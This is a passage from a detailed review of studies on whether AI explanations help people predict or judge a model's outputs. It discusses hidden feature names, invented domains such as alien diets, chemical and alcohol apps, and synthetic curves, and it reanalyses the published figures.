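Researchers can show explanations during a test and still make it harder to copy the model's answer from them. In *The Reverse Turing Test for Evaluating Interpretability Methods on Unknown Tasks*, Gonzalez and Søgaard (2020) tested people with LIME explanations on five tasks. According to González's more detailed account, the researchers hid the model's output and probabilities, made the highlights grey so that their colour couldn't reveal the class, and included a condition with random explanations. LIME significantly improved predictions on two familiar tasks, classifying sentiment and detecting hate speech. It had no significant effect on accuracy when the researchers kept the task secret, whether the task was to identify the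 tense of the main verb or the number of the subject (singular or plural). Perhaps grey highlights helped mainly when people could use their own knowledge to infer an answer from an important word. But with only 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit on the secret tasks.

*HIVE* (2021), a set of tests for explanations of image classifiers, includes a task in which participants compare several explanations at once. A similar task could work for reading comprehension. Participants would see one set of highlights for the model's actual answer and others for answers it might have given, such as "9th century", and would have to decide which answer was the model's. Because every candidate would have highlights, participants couldn't identify the model's answer just by seeing which one was highlighted.

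### Did people learn the last-word rule?

The gains show that highlights helped people predict answers they would never have given themselves. Some participants may well have discovered the rule. If "recorded" is highlighted both at the end of the question and in the passage, and the model then answers "recorded", the pattern isn't hard to spot. Others may have learned only that the answer was usually a certain kind of highlighted word. González and colleagues report no test that separates these two groups.

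If the appendix figures weight all 35 answers equally, we can calculate how scores changed after the first 15. With plain gradients, people matched the last-word model on about 57% of the first 15 questions on ordinary passages and 69% of the rest. We would expect this fairly high early score if the highlights often pointed to the answer. With integrated gradients, people matched the model on about 2% at first and 58% later, while the average time per question fell from about 75 seconds to 17. The 2% is suspiciously low, since even the group without explanations did better, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the highlights had been there from the start, so a rise this steep suggests that people learned something while using integrated gradients.

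Their speed doesn't show what they learned, because people can answer quickly either by using the rule or by copying a highlighted word. Using the rule only requires reading the last word of the question and finding it in the passage.

To find out whether people had learned the rule or had been copying, researchers could remove both the highlights and the feedback after the training questions, then ask for predictions on new ones. A comparison group would train with feedback alone. Anyone who had learned the rule should match the last-word model on most of the new questions, while people who had been copying should drop to roughly the comparison group's level. Individual scores would be more useful than averages, because an average of 50% could mean that half the participants knew the rule or that everyone had a vague idea of it.

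Rewording a question would be a more direct check. "In which century was the word Norman first recorded in Latin?" has the same true answer as the original question but a different last word. A person who knows the rule should change her prediction from "recorded" to "Latin". Someone who has only noticed that the model tends to choose verbs, or words that make no sense as answers, would have no reason to change hers.

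Researchers could also put misleading highlights on some test items. Suppose the reworded question appeared with "9th century" highlighted in the passage. A participant who copies the highlight would choose "9th century", which is also the true answer, while one who had learned the rule would still choose "Latin".

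## Hiding the names of the features

González and colleagues made task knowledge useless by training a model to give absurd answers. Researchers can also keep the model sensible and hide what the data are about. Someone who reads that a person has a master's degree may guess that a model will predict a high income, but that guess is much harder to make from "feature A: 0.85". Chen and colleagues hid names this way in an experiment on income, which they ran to illustrate a theoretical framework. In that framework, people without task knowledge can learn to predict a model's output, but can't use an explanation to judge whether the output is right.

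### Three things to understand

Chen and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that tested whether explanations improve people's understanding. Every quantitative measure they found concerned the true answer (*Y*), the model's output (*Ŷ*) or the model's error (*Z*). In simulation tests, people predict the model's output. Other studies show people the output and measure whether they make better decisions, or whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

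People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model that makes only two checks on each input is easy to simulate, but if the task is hard, its users may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

The framework also divides tasks by whether people know the true answer. In an emulation task they do, because the model is meant to reproduce human judgements, such as the topic of an article or the object in a photo. In a discovery task, people can't reliably tell the answer from the input, such as whether a hotel review is fake or whether a defendant with a given record will reoffend. Chen and colleagues treat the two kinds as ends of a scale. Hase and Bansal's film reviews are close to the emulation end, and their income records are closer to the discovery end.

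For an emulation task with a hidden output, the framework's diagram has an arrow showing that the person's knowledge of the true answer influences her guess at the output. This influence makes simulation scores hard to interpret. In a discovery task, her opinion about the true answer may influence her guess in the same way, but that opinion may be wrong.

In an emulation task, a person who can see the output knows both the true answer and the model's answer, so she also knows whether the model is wrong. An explanation may still help her predict the model's outputs on other items, which is useful to an engineer looking for faults. In a discovery task, she can see the output but doesn't know whether to believe it, and many researchers hope that explanations will help her decide.

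### What an explanation can add

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about explanations derived from the model alone. Feature attributions such as LIME are usually of this kind. The theorems describe the most such an explanation could achieve, because they assume people make the best use of what they see.

One theorem is about predicting the model. Even a person with no task knowledge can predict its output better with an explanation than without one. If a superscript H marks her guess and *X* is the input, then

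P(*Ŷ*ᴴ = *Ŷ*) when she sees *X* and *E* can be higher than P(*Ŷ*ᴴ = *Ŷ*) when she sees only *X*

This is possible because the output and the explanation both depend on the model, so the explanation carries information about the output. The theorem does not guarantee that people will learn anything from a particular explanation.

The other theorem is about judging the model. If a person without task knowledge can already see the output, adding an explanation can't improve her judgement of the true answer:

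best P(*Y*ᴴ = *Y*) with *X*, *Ŷ* and *E* = best P(*Y*ᴴ = *Y*) with *X* and *Ŷ* = P(*Ŷ* = *Y*)

The last term is the model's own accuracy, which she can match by copying every output. The same limit applies to how well she can judge whether the model is wrong, because when there are only two possible answers, knowing that the output is wrong is the same as knowing the true answer.

To see why, recall that *g* is the model's mapping from inputs to outputs. The explanation depends only on *g* and *X*, so someone who knew both completely would learn nothing new from it:

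P(*Y* | *X*, *g*, *E*) = P(*Y* | *X*, *g*)

In practice she doesn't know *g*. She has seen one output, and the explanation may well tell her more about the model. The proof therefore needs the further assumption that the output is already the model's best prediction of the true answer. If it is, learning more about the model can't lead her to a better answer.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the limit with an alien who doesn't understand English and sees the word "basketball" as only a string of bits. Suppose a model sorts articles by topic, and its explanations keep highlighting that string when the output is "sports". The alien could learn to predict "sports" when the string appeared. It would then know something about the model's rule, but it couldn't tell whether an article was really about sports or whether the string was a good reason to think so. An English speaker could judge both,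 and would be suspicious if the explanations highlighted "the" instead.

The alien would make an ideal participant in a simulation test, because it has no opinion of its own to fall back on.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result about a very different decision-maker, who knows exactly how inputs, outputs, explanations and true answers go together and always chooses the best action. If *R* is the average quality of her decisions, then

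*R* with *X*, *Ŷ* and *E* = *R* with *X* and *Ŷ*

Neither she nor the alien gains anything from the explanation. She could have worked out everything useful in it herself, and the alien doesn't know what it means for the true answer. Real people are somewhere in between. Guo and colleagues point out that a person may take in only a vague version of the input, and that an explanation can help if it is easier to use than the full details.

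Better decisions don't prove that the content of the explanations helped, though. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about which words the model relied on, so their gain must have come from something else, perhaps more careful reading.

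### When the output is not the best prediction

The assumption that a model outputs its best prediction fails for many real systems. A hospital might set a screening model to output "disease" whenever it estimates a probability above 10%, because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The model would then output "disease" for a patient at 15%, who is probably healthy. The alien could improve on this output without knowing any medicine if it saw the 15% and knew that the model's probabilities were accurate.

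An output can also be the most likely answer and still leave out useful information. Suppose a model is 60% confident in 50 outputs and 95% confident in another 50, and that these figures are accurate. We would expect 22.5 errors, 20 of them among the less confident outputs. A person with time to check 50 outputs would find about 11 errors if she picked at random, but about 20 if she used the confidence figures to choose. Her best guess for each output would still be that the model is right. The theorem therefore holds if she has to give a yes-or-no verdict on every output, but not if we measure how well she can tell risky outputs from safe ones.

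Whether this is a counterexample depends on what we count as an explanation. Chen and colleagues include confidence figures in their list of explanations from earlier studies. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about her work with Guo and Ustun, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that many people leave such figures out of explainable AI. She says that the probability that a prediction is correct gives people direct information about the true answer. Feature scores help only indirectly, by letting people compare how the model uses the features with their own idea of how the features relate to the answer. The theorem is much more convincing for feature scores alone, but the standard LIME display combines them with confidence figures.

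People also can't rely on a model's confidence until someone has compared it with true answers, so confidence isn't purely information about the model. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information to explanations. For example, a designer could tell users how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word in a hotel review.

Without such figures, people need task knowledge to judge an output from its explanation. Chen and colleagues describe two intuitions people might use. One is about whether the model used a relevant feature. The other is about the direction of a feature's effect, for example whether more education should make a high income more or less likely.

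People's knowledge of a task can be wrong. In one well-known dataset, the word "Chicago" is a reliable sign that a review is fake, partly because crowd workers wrote the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago. Most people would think the word is irrelevant, so a person who used her task knowledge to overrule the model for relying on it would often be making a mistake.

### Eight income profiles

Chen and colleagues recruited 242 people on Prolific, a website for research participants, and asked them whether various people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave a person's education and age. Participants also saw a model's output and an explanation that pointed to either education or age as the key information. The researchers wrote the outputs and explanations themselves instead of using an actual model, so they could combine them however they liked.

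Of the 242 participants, 136 saw the real names of the features. The other 106 saw "feature A" and "feature B", with values between 0 and 1. For example, a 25-year-old with a master's degree appeared as 0.85 on feature A and 0.13 on feature B.

Before the test, the group with real names said whether they thought income rises with education, falls with it or is unrelated to it, and answered the same question about age. They also said which of the two was the better guide to income, and how confident they were about that. Only 70 of the 136 gave the answers the researchers had in mind, that income rises with both and that education is the better guide. If the researchers had assumed everyone shared these intuitions, they would have been wrong about almost half of the group.

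Each participant saw eight profiles. Four were of people aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and four were of people aged 46 to 49 who had only finished middle school. In both cases education and age suggest different incomes, so a person's prediction depends on which one they consider more important. Someone with the assumed intuitions should expect the young graduates to earn more than $50,000 and the older people to earn less.

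Half of the model's outputs matched this expectation and half contradicted it. For each output, the explanation pointed to education in one profile and to age in another. The table shows how each combination of output and explanation fits the assumed intuitions, and how often the 70 people who held those intuitions agreed with the model.

| Output | Highlighted feature | Fits relevance? | Fits direction? | Young graduates | Older people | Both |
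|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Education | Yes | Yes | 85.71% | 95.71% | 90.71% |
| Expected | Age | No | No | 74.29% | 92.86% | 83.57% |
| Opposite | Age | No | Yes | 32.86% | 17.14% | 25.00% |
| Opposite | Education | Yes | No | 28.57% | 15.71% | 22.14% |

For instance, when a model predicts that a young graduate earns under $50,000, an explanation that points to age fits the intuition about direction, because young people usually earn less. But it doesn't fit the intuition about relevance, because education should matter more.

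Asking participants about their intuitions in advance is better than guessing what they believe, but it doesn't show what each of them would have said about a given profile. A person can think education is the better guide and still doubt that a 23-year-old earns more than $50,000. This may be why some of the 70 rejected the expected output for a graduate even when the explanation pointed to education. Identifying each participant's disagreement items would have required their unaided answer to every profile.

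### What changed without names

Participants who saw the features' real names agreed with the model 54.32% of the time, while those who saw "feature A" and "feature B" agreed 70.64% of the time (p < .001). Someone who ignored the model and answered from the assumed intuitions would agree with exactly half of its outputs, which would explain why the first figure is close to 50%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions "over-rely" on the model. But they invented the profiles, so there were no true incomes to show whether participants followed the model too often. Under their own theorem, a person with no task knowledge can do no better than copy every output. Participants who were not shown the feature names disagreed with the model on about 29% of their answers, perhaps because the researchers told them in the instructions that the AI was imperfect and that the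 explanations would hopefully help people find its mistakes.

The difference of 16 points may not be entirely due to the names, because the two groups differed in other ways:

- Only the group with real names answered the questions about income beforehand, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own views during the test.
- The group without names read that a neural network had combined education, age and other information into the two features. This may have made the model seem more sophisticated.
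- The group without names also saw decimals instead of familiar descriptions such as "middle school".

A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same questions, instructions and numbers, and change only the names.

Hiding the names also probably did not remove all the useful intuitions. A table in the paper's appendix seems meant to show how often the group without names agreed with each profile, but its eight figures are almost certainly standard deviations, printed by mistake. They average only about 45%, far below the reported agreement of 70.64%. The first figure, 40.75%, is the standard deviation we would get if either 84 or 22 of the 106 participants had agreed. Taking the larger of the two possible numbers for every profile gives an average agreement of exactly 70.64%, and any other choice would give a lower average.

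From these reconstructed numbers, we can compare how the explanations affected the two groups:

| Agreement with the model | Names shown (70 people) | Names hidden (106 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation fits direction | 57.9% | 77.6% |
| Explanation doesn't fit direction | 52.9% | 63.7% |
| Explanation points to education (feature A) | 56.4% | 70.0% |
| Explanation points to age (feature B) | 54.3% | 71.2% |

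People who didn't see the names agreed with the model almost equally often whichever feature the explanation pointed to, as we would expect, since they didn't know what the features were. But they agreed about 14 points more often when a high value went with a high income, or a low value with a low income. They seem to have assumed that bigger numbers mean more money. Among the 70 people who saw the names, the difference was only 5 points.

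So hiding feature names can remove intuitions about relevance while leaving intuitions about direction intact. Researchers could address this by reversing each feature's scale for half of the participants, so that 0.85 sometimes stands for little education. They could also hide the class names, as Poché and colleagues did in their tests with language models, so that participants couldn't associate a high number with "over $50,000".

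### What the explanations changed

Chen and colleagues compared the 90.71% in the first row of the profile table with each of the other three averages, and all three differences were statistically significant. As they point out, though, the two largest differences, from 25.00% and 22.14%, aren't evidence that the explanations had any effect, because the model's output changed along with the explanation. A participant who ignored the explanations would still have accepted the outputs she expected and rejected the others.

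The comparison between 90.71% and 83.57% is more informative because the outputs and the two kinds of people are the same in both cases. Only the highlighted feature differs, apart from small changes in age that the researchers balanced across participants. Agreement fell by about 7 points (p = .017) when the explanation highlighted age instead of education.

Participants agreed on 127 of 140 answers when the explanation pointed to education and on 117 when it pointed to age. Eight of the ten lost agreements were about the young graduates. Nearly everyone accepted the output for the older people, whichever feature the explanation pointed to. The explanation's effect is probably real, but it is small compared with the change of more than 60 points in agreement that depended on whether the output matched participants' expectations.

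The 25.00% and 22.14% can also be compared, since the outputs are the same in both rows, though Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison. The difference is only four answers out of 140, but the explanations could still have mattered. In both rows the explanation fitted one intuition and violated the other, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

We also cannot attribute the drop from 90.71% to 83.57% to one intuition alone, because the explanation fitted both intuitions in the first row and neither in the second. If the two effects add up, we can estimate them from all four rows. By this estimate, an explanation with the wrong direction lowered agreement by 5 points, and one that pointed to the wrong feature lowered it by about 2.

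### Why agreement doesn't measure learning

These results show people using their intuitions to decide whether to accept a model's output, but they don't show whether anyone learned how the model works. Participants could always see the output, so they never had to predict it, and they answered a question about a person's income, not about the model. A participant could understand the model perfectly and still disagree with it often because she thought it was wrong, or agree with it every time while knowing nothing about it.

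The experiment could not have measured learning even if participants had been asked to predict the outputs, because there was no sensible rule to learn. Each participant saw four graduates of nearly the same age. The output was "over $50,000" for two of them and "under $50,000" for the other two, and in each pair, one output came with an explanation that pointed to education. The researchers needed these contradictions to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the output. To make the contradictions believable, they told participants that the model also used many other factors.

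Hiding the names would be more useful in a simulation test with a consistent model. One group could study examples and explanations with the real feature names, and another could study the same material with the names hidden. Both groups would then predict the model's outputs on new profiles without seeing explanations. Each group would need its own no-explanation baseline. If explanations improved predictions even when the names were hidden, and the researchers had randomised the direction of the scales, the gain would be unlikely to come from task knowledge.

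If explanations helped only the group with real names, the result would be harder to interpret. The names might have let participants guess the outputs from what they already knew about income. But a rule like "education counts twice as much as age" is also easier to remember than the same rule about feature A and feature B, and a person who remembers it has learned something about the model.

The researchers could separate these possibilities by keeping the names and choosing a model whose rule contradicts what people expect, such as one that predicts lower incomes for people with more education. Participants could still use the names to remember the rule, but not to guess it.

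## Unfamiliar and invented domains

Besides hiding feature names or planting artificial signals in the data, researchers can limit what participants already know by setting the task in a real domain that few people know, such as chemical safety, or in an invented one, such as the diet of aliens. Participants may still have hunches about a real domain, some of which will be right, but nobody can know the answers in an invented domain beforehand because the researchers make them up.

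### Alcohol and chemicals

Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin compared a familiar and an unfamiliar subject in four experiments, published in 2023, with 720 participants in total. About half the participants tested SafeLimit, an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used a person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten. The others tested ChemSafe, which judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases and logic as SafeLimit but renamed the features, so that units of alcohol became pH and body weight became "occupational exposure limit".

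Participants first studied 16 cases, each with the app's decision and a one-sentence explanation. Some received counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol". Others received causal explanations with the same content. In this version, Zoe was under the limit "because she drank few units of alcohol". Everyone then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations.

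In the first experiment, participants predicted the app's decisions on the new cases. In the second, they imagined themselves in each case and said whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The last two experiments repeated these tasks with an app that reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less put people over the limit.

| Answers that matched the app | Alcohol | Chemicals |
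|---|---|---|
| Predicting the normal app | 66% | 56% |
| Deciding for oneself, normal app | 63% | 57% |
| Predicting the reversed app | 42% | 52% |
| Deciding for oneself, reversed app | 43% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the difference between alcohol and chemicals is statistically significant in every row. Participants who predicted the reversed app's decisions about alcohol did worse than chance, yet they were more confident than those who predicted its decisions about chemicals.

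The reversed app lets us estimate how much people learned and how much they already believed. Someone who ignored the 16 studied cases and relied on her own beliefs would give the same answers in both prediction experiments. If she matched the normal app 66% of the time, she would match the reversed one 34% of the time. Someone who relied only on the studied cases would do equally well with both. If the two influences simply add up, then

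normal app = 50 + learning + prior beliefs

reversed app = 50 + learning − prior beliefs

This gives 4 points for learning for both alcohol and chemicals, and 12 points for prior beliefs for alcohol compared with 2 for chemicals. The published test statistics imply a margin of roughly 2 points on each figure. By this estimate, people learned equally little about both apps, and the familiar subject's advantage came from what they already believed about alcohol.

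The estimate compares separate groups of people and assumes that they learn an absurd rule as easily as a sensible one. If participants dismissed the reversed explanations about alcohol as nonsense, people who saw the normal ones may have learned more than the 4-point estimate suggests. The test was also hard, because the psychologists chose cases close to the legal limit. No group saw the app's decisions without explanations, so even the 4 points may come entirely from seeing the decisions.

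### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

People predicted the app equally well after counterfactual and causal explanations, although they rated the counterfactual ones as more helpful when the app was normal. The type of explanation otherwise mattered only when people made their own decisions with the normal app. Those who had read counterfactual explanations then matched the app slightly more often.

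But a person's own decision, like her agreement with a model's output, is poor evidence of what she knows about the model. She may correctly expect SafeLimit to predict that she is under the limit and still refuse to drive. The psychologists excluded 49 people who strongly opposed handling unfamiliar chemicals or driving after even one drink, but milder caution would have remained. With the reversed app, a high score could mean that someone was willing to drive drunk because the app classed them as under the limit.

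The detailed results suggest the counterfactual explanations may have changed people's caution more than their knowledge. Judging by the midpoints of the published intervals, these explanations raised agreement by about 15 points on cases the app considered safe and lowered it by about 8 points on cases it considered unsafe. So readers of counterfactual explanations were more willing to go ahead in both kinds of case. Participants as a whole were more cautious than the app, so becoming more willing could have improved their scores even if they understood the app no better. The psychologists instead suggest that explanations are more useful when they mention a bad outcome, which counterfactual explanations do in the safe cases and causal explanations do in the unsafe ones.

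### Rules that stay on the screen

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) told participants that a machine-learning system had learned which meals various aliens liked, or which medicines they needed. The system did not exist, and the researchers wrote its rules by hand. One line of a typical explanation meant that if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, it wants dairy or vegetables. A dictionary on the screen listed the foods in each category, so participants didn't need to know, for example, that rice is a grain.

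Participants answered three types of question:

- **Simulation:** they chose a meal or medicine that fitted the rules.
- **Verification:** they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** they judged whether a change in one fact, such as the weather, would change the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same conditions reappeared in them, and how many new concepts they contained. For example, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a forerunner of the study, an alien counts as "windy" if it is "checking the news" or "coughing". Participants couldn't guess this from the word's ordinary meaning, so they had to look up the definition before applying any rule about windy aliens.

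Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer when the rules became more complex.

| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
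| Concepts defined on separate lines instead of written out in place | 7.9 seconds | 13 seconds |
| One more category in each outcome | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The effects in the first two rows were significant for both recipes and medicines, and those in the last row were significant for neither. The effects of length were significant for only one of the two, and the paper's text and table differ on which. The result for separate definitions is surprising, because naming a complicated condition should make the rules easier to read. Lage and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to scan the rules when they had to look in two places.

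None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because people took as long as they needed. The type of question mattered more. The odds of answering correctly were 31% to 82% lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions, depending on the experiment, although the smallest difference was not significant. Lage and colleagues think counterfactual questions were harder because people first worked out the answer for the original situation and then had to reason again about the changed one.

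Participants in this design had almost no prior knowledge of the task, but they also didn't need to learn the rules. The complete rules were on the screen during every question, and each question introduced a different alien, partly to discourage people from generalising. A participant could follow the rules and forget them immediately afterwards. This suited the study's purpose, which was to find out what makes explanations easy to use.

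Such a test doesn't measure learning, but it can eliminate explanations, because people who can't apply a rule while looking at it are unlikely to apply it from memory. To test learning as well, researchers would have to ask several questions about the same alien before removing the rules.

### Learning to feed aliens

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had people discover a rule for themselves by playing an online game. Players look after a group of aliens called shubs. In each of 12 rounds, they choose how many leaves of five plants to feed the shubs, from none to six of each. A model determines how much the group grows or shrinks. After every second round, players see a summary of their last two choices and the results. Half of the players, chosen at random, also see counterfactual explanations, which show a different choice of leaves that would have worked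 better.

In the first experiment, the group grew faster with more leaves of plant 2, up to five, but only if the player also gave one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The second experiment dropped the condition about plant 5. The researchers analysed results from 39 players in the first experiment and 43 in the second.

Explanations made a large difference in both experiments. Players started with 20 shubs, and by the last round of the first experiment, nobody without explanations had more than the minimum of two. Players with explanations did significantly better from round nine. In the second experiment, which was easier, some players without explanations increased their group, but those with explanations were ahead from round five.

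These gains can't come from already knowing what shubs eat. But the players with explanations also received more information than the others. Only about 9% of the possible diets in the first experiment met all three conditions, and about 20% met both conditions in the second, so a player choosing at random would rarely find a good one. The explanations regularly showed players a better diet than the one they had chosen. They could copy it in the next round and watch their group grow without knowing which plants mattered. A fairer comparison group would see equally good diets as examples with their results.

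After the game, players answered a questionnaire about which plants were relevant to growth and which were not. In the first experiment, players with explanations classified an average of 3.0 plants correctly on the question about relevant plants, compared with 1.9 for the other group. Copying alone would not produce this difference, so some players probably learned part of the rule.

In the second experiment, the average scores were almost the same, at 3.2 with explanations and 3.0 without. Kuhl and colleagues warn that this measure may be too crude, because everyone with explanations knew that plant 2 was relevant, compared with 57% of the other players. However, the same figures suggest that the group with explanations understood the rest of the rule poorly. The scores seem to count correct answers about all five plants, so a player who marked only plant 2 as relevant would score 4, missing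 only plant 4. To average 3.2, the players with explanations must have marked an average of at least 0.8 irrelevant plants as relevant. They may have done well in the game because the explanations kept giving them good diets.

Another Alien Zoo experiment, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), found that players learned more from suggestions close to their own choices than from those restricted to plausible combinations. A close suggestion changes less, so players may find it easier to see which plant made the difference, though the suggestion is also easy to copy.

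Kuhl and colleagues contrast their results with a 2009 experiment by Brian Lim and colleagues, in which counterfactual-style explanations of a system with abstract features A, B and C gave people no advantage. Kuhl's team suggests that people learn more from an engaging, interactive task. But Lim's participants saw all the explanations before the test, so they had no fresh suggestions to copy during it. To separate these two possible reasons for the difference, researchers could stop the explanations halfway through the Alien Zoo game and remove the plants the player had been using most, except those the shubs need.

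### More is better, more is riskier

Even in an invented world, people have general expectations about quantities. They may assume that more food makes animals grow, or that more of a chemical is more dangerous. Chen and colleagues' participants, who saw only "feature A" and "feature B", similarly seem to have assumed that high numbers went with high incomes.

Kuhl and colleagues anticipated that players might expect more food to be better. They made the benefit of plant 2 stop at five leaves, so that players couldn't succeed just by choosing the maximum. The rule for plant 4 is stricter, because more than two leaves prevent the shubs from benefiting from plant 2. These rules make players who act on the expectation fail, but they don't remove the expectation itself.

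That could explain part of the difference between the groups. A player without explanations might keep adding leaves and conclude that nothing works. A player with explanations would soon see a suggestion with only one or two leaves of plant 4 and could correct her mistake without learning what the other plants do. Players' choices in the first round, before any feedback, would show how many started with this expectation.

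In the chemical experiments, the same kind of expectation may have misled people. Someone who drinks a fixed amount of alcohol in less time is more likely to be over the limit, because her body has had less time to break it down. ChemSafe kept the logic of the alcohol cases, so a short exposure should have counted as more dangerous than a long one. Most people would expect the opposite, and an example in the paper's introduction also treats the longer exposure as more dangerous. The 2 points we attributed to prior beliefs about chemicals may be the net effect of helpful and misleading hunches that partly cancelled out.

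### Taking a rule to a second model

People who have learned one model's rule may also apply it where it doesn't hold. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied this with pairs of related models. One pair estimated a person's risk of diabetes and of heart disease, and another estimated the amounts of fine and coarse particles in polluted air.

The explanations gave each feature a weight. To estimate the output, a participant multiplied each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average, then added up the results. Some weights were similar in both models of a pair, while others changed considerably. From the diabetes model to the heart disease model, body mass index kept about the same weight and age became 1.6 times as influential. The effect of blood sugar shrank to about a fifth of its size and changed direction.

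All participants received explanations of the first model. For the second model, one group received no explanation and another saw that model's weights. A third group saw the first model's weights with instructions for converting them, the method the researchers had developed. In the experiment on related predictions, such as those for the two diseases, a fourth group saw only the first model's weights.

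In the first study, 16 students thought aloud while they worked. Those with no explanation of the second model tended to use the first model's weights for both models. In a separate study, 14 students worked with two models that predicted the same thing from partly different features. Without an explanation of the second model, some students copied the old weights into the same positions on the screen, even where a different feature was now in that position. One student adjusted the weights by around 10%.

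If a participant knows only that the two models are related, the first model's weights may be her best guess, and for body mass index they would be nearly right. Keeping them becomes a mistake once she has evidence that the second model's weights differ. Participants did get such evidence, because they saw the actual outputs after each attempt. But an output combines the effects of several features, so a participant can't tell from an error which weight is wrong.

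Larger online experiments followed, with 400 people for related predictions and 222 for different features. Participants first made estimates with the weights hidden, then saw the explanation and could revise their estimates. Unlike Lage and colleagues' participants, they had to remember the weights for their first estimate, though a calculator did the arithmetic. They could earn a bonus for accurate answers.

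People who saw how to convert the weights generally made the most accurate estimates for the second model. They were also better than the other groups at judging how much the weights differed between related predictions. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method reduces overgeneralisation. The accuracy results are only partial evidence of learning, because the analysis seems to combine estimates made before and after the explanation appeared. The questions about how the weights differed are better evidence, since participants answered them from memory. But some students found the conversions too complicated and preferred to see only the second model's weights.

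Because the subjects were real, participants could also use what they already knew. One student expected higher temperatures to increase fine-particle pollution, and another said that knowing about heart disease would help. Someone who correctly gives age a large weight for heart disease may have adapted what she learned about the diabetes model, or may already have known that older people have more heart attacks.

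An invented subject would avoid this confusion. For instance, players who had learned to feed the shubs could then feed a second alien species that needs five leaves of plant 4 instead of one or two, but otherwise follows the same rule. They would see how well each diet worked but get no explanations. Players who had learned the original rule should try their old diet, see it fail and then experiment with one plant at a time, keeping what still works. Those who had only memorised a successful diet would not know what to change.

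## Artificial signals with a known decision rule

Players have hunches about what shubs eat because they already know about food. That kind of knowledge helps far less with a curve whose axes have no labels. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people such curves and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. They also controlled explanation correctness, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the output. Researchers can rarely do this with a real model because they don't know exactly what it relies on.

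### The trouble with photographs

Many studies of explanations use photographs with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. People can usually recognise what a photograph shows, so they may do well whatever the heatmap looks like.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people a photo, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Anyone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can answer that without learning about the classifier. On a mix of ordinary photos and photos altered to fool the classifier, people were right 72.4% of the time without heatmaps and 72.6% with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common method. With heatmaps that marked the most eye-catching object and didn't depend on the classifier, they were right 72.1% of the time. On ordinary photos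 alone, heatmaps raised accuracy from about 85% to as much as 89%. But people were often right even when the heatmap barely touched the object, and how well it covered the object hardly predicted whether they were right.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a true simulation test. People studied images with a model's outputs, and some also saw heatmaps. They all then predicted the model's outputs on new images without heatmaps. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The researchers balanced its correct and incorrect outputs, as Hase and Bansal did. After three training sessions, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 84%, against 63% for people who had seen none.

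Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge in their test with a model that classified leaves from two plant families, because they expected few participants to know any botany. Yet people without heatmaps scored 70% after five examples and 79% after fifteen, because they could see differences between the leaves without knowing botany. To rule this out, a test has to use inputs whose classes people can't easily tell apart by eye.

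Colin and colleagues also found that the explanation methods that scored best on a standard measure of correctness were not the most useful to people. But these methods also differ in many other ways, such as how complicated their heatmaps look. To test whether correctness itself matters, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else the same.

### A bump in a random curve

Each curve in the experiment by Baer and colleagues had 200 points and was based on a random walk, in which each point adds a small random step to the point before, much like a chart of share prices. The researchers added a feature 30 points long at a random place in each curve. The feature was a peak of height 1 in class A and a valley of depth 1 in class B.

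The researchers presented each curve's true class as the AI's output instead of using a real AI, so the output was always right and they knew the exact rule behind it.

The random walk makes the feature hard to find. The documentation for xaitimesynth, the software that generated the curves, defines the step size as the standard deviation of the random steps, which was 0.15 here. Over 30 steps, a walk therefore typically drifts by about

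0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.82

This is nearly the height of the feature. A curve has several natural peaks and valleys of similar size, so a person who sees only the curve can't easily tell which one the researchers added.

A heatmap over the curve showed where to look. Baer and colleagues started from the feature's exact location, added random noise and smoothed the result, so that it resembled the output of a real attribution method. For less correct explanations, they first shifted the highlighted region to the left or right, choosing the direction at random. The correctness level is the share of the highlighted region that still overlapped the feature:

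| Correctness | Shift | Part of the highlight on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | all 30 points |
| 85% | 4.5 points | 25.5 points |
| 70% | 9 points | 21 points |
| 55% | 13.5 points | 16.5 points |

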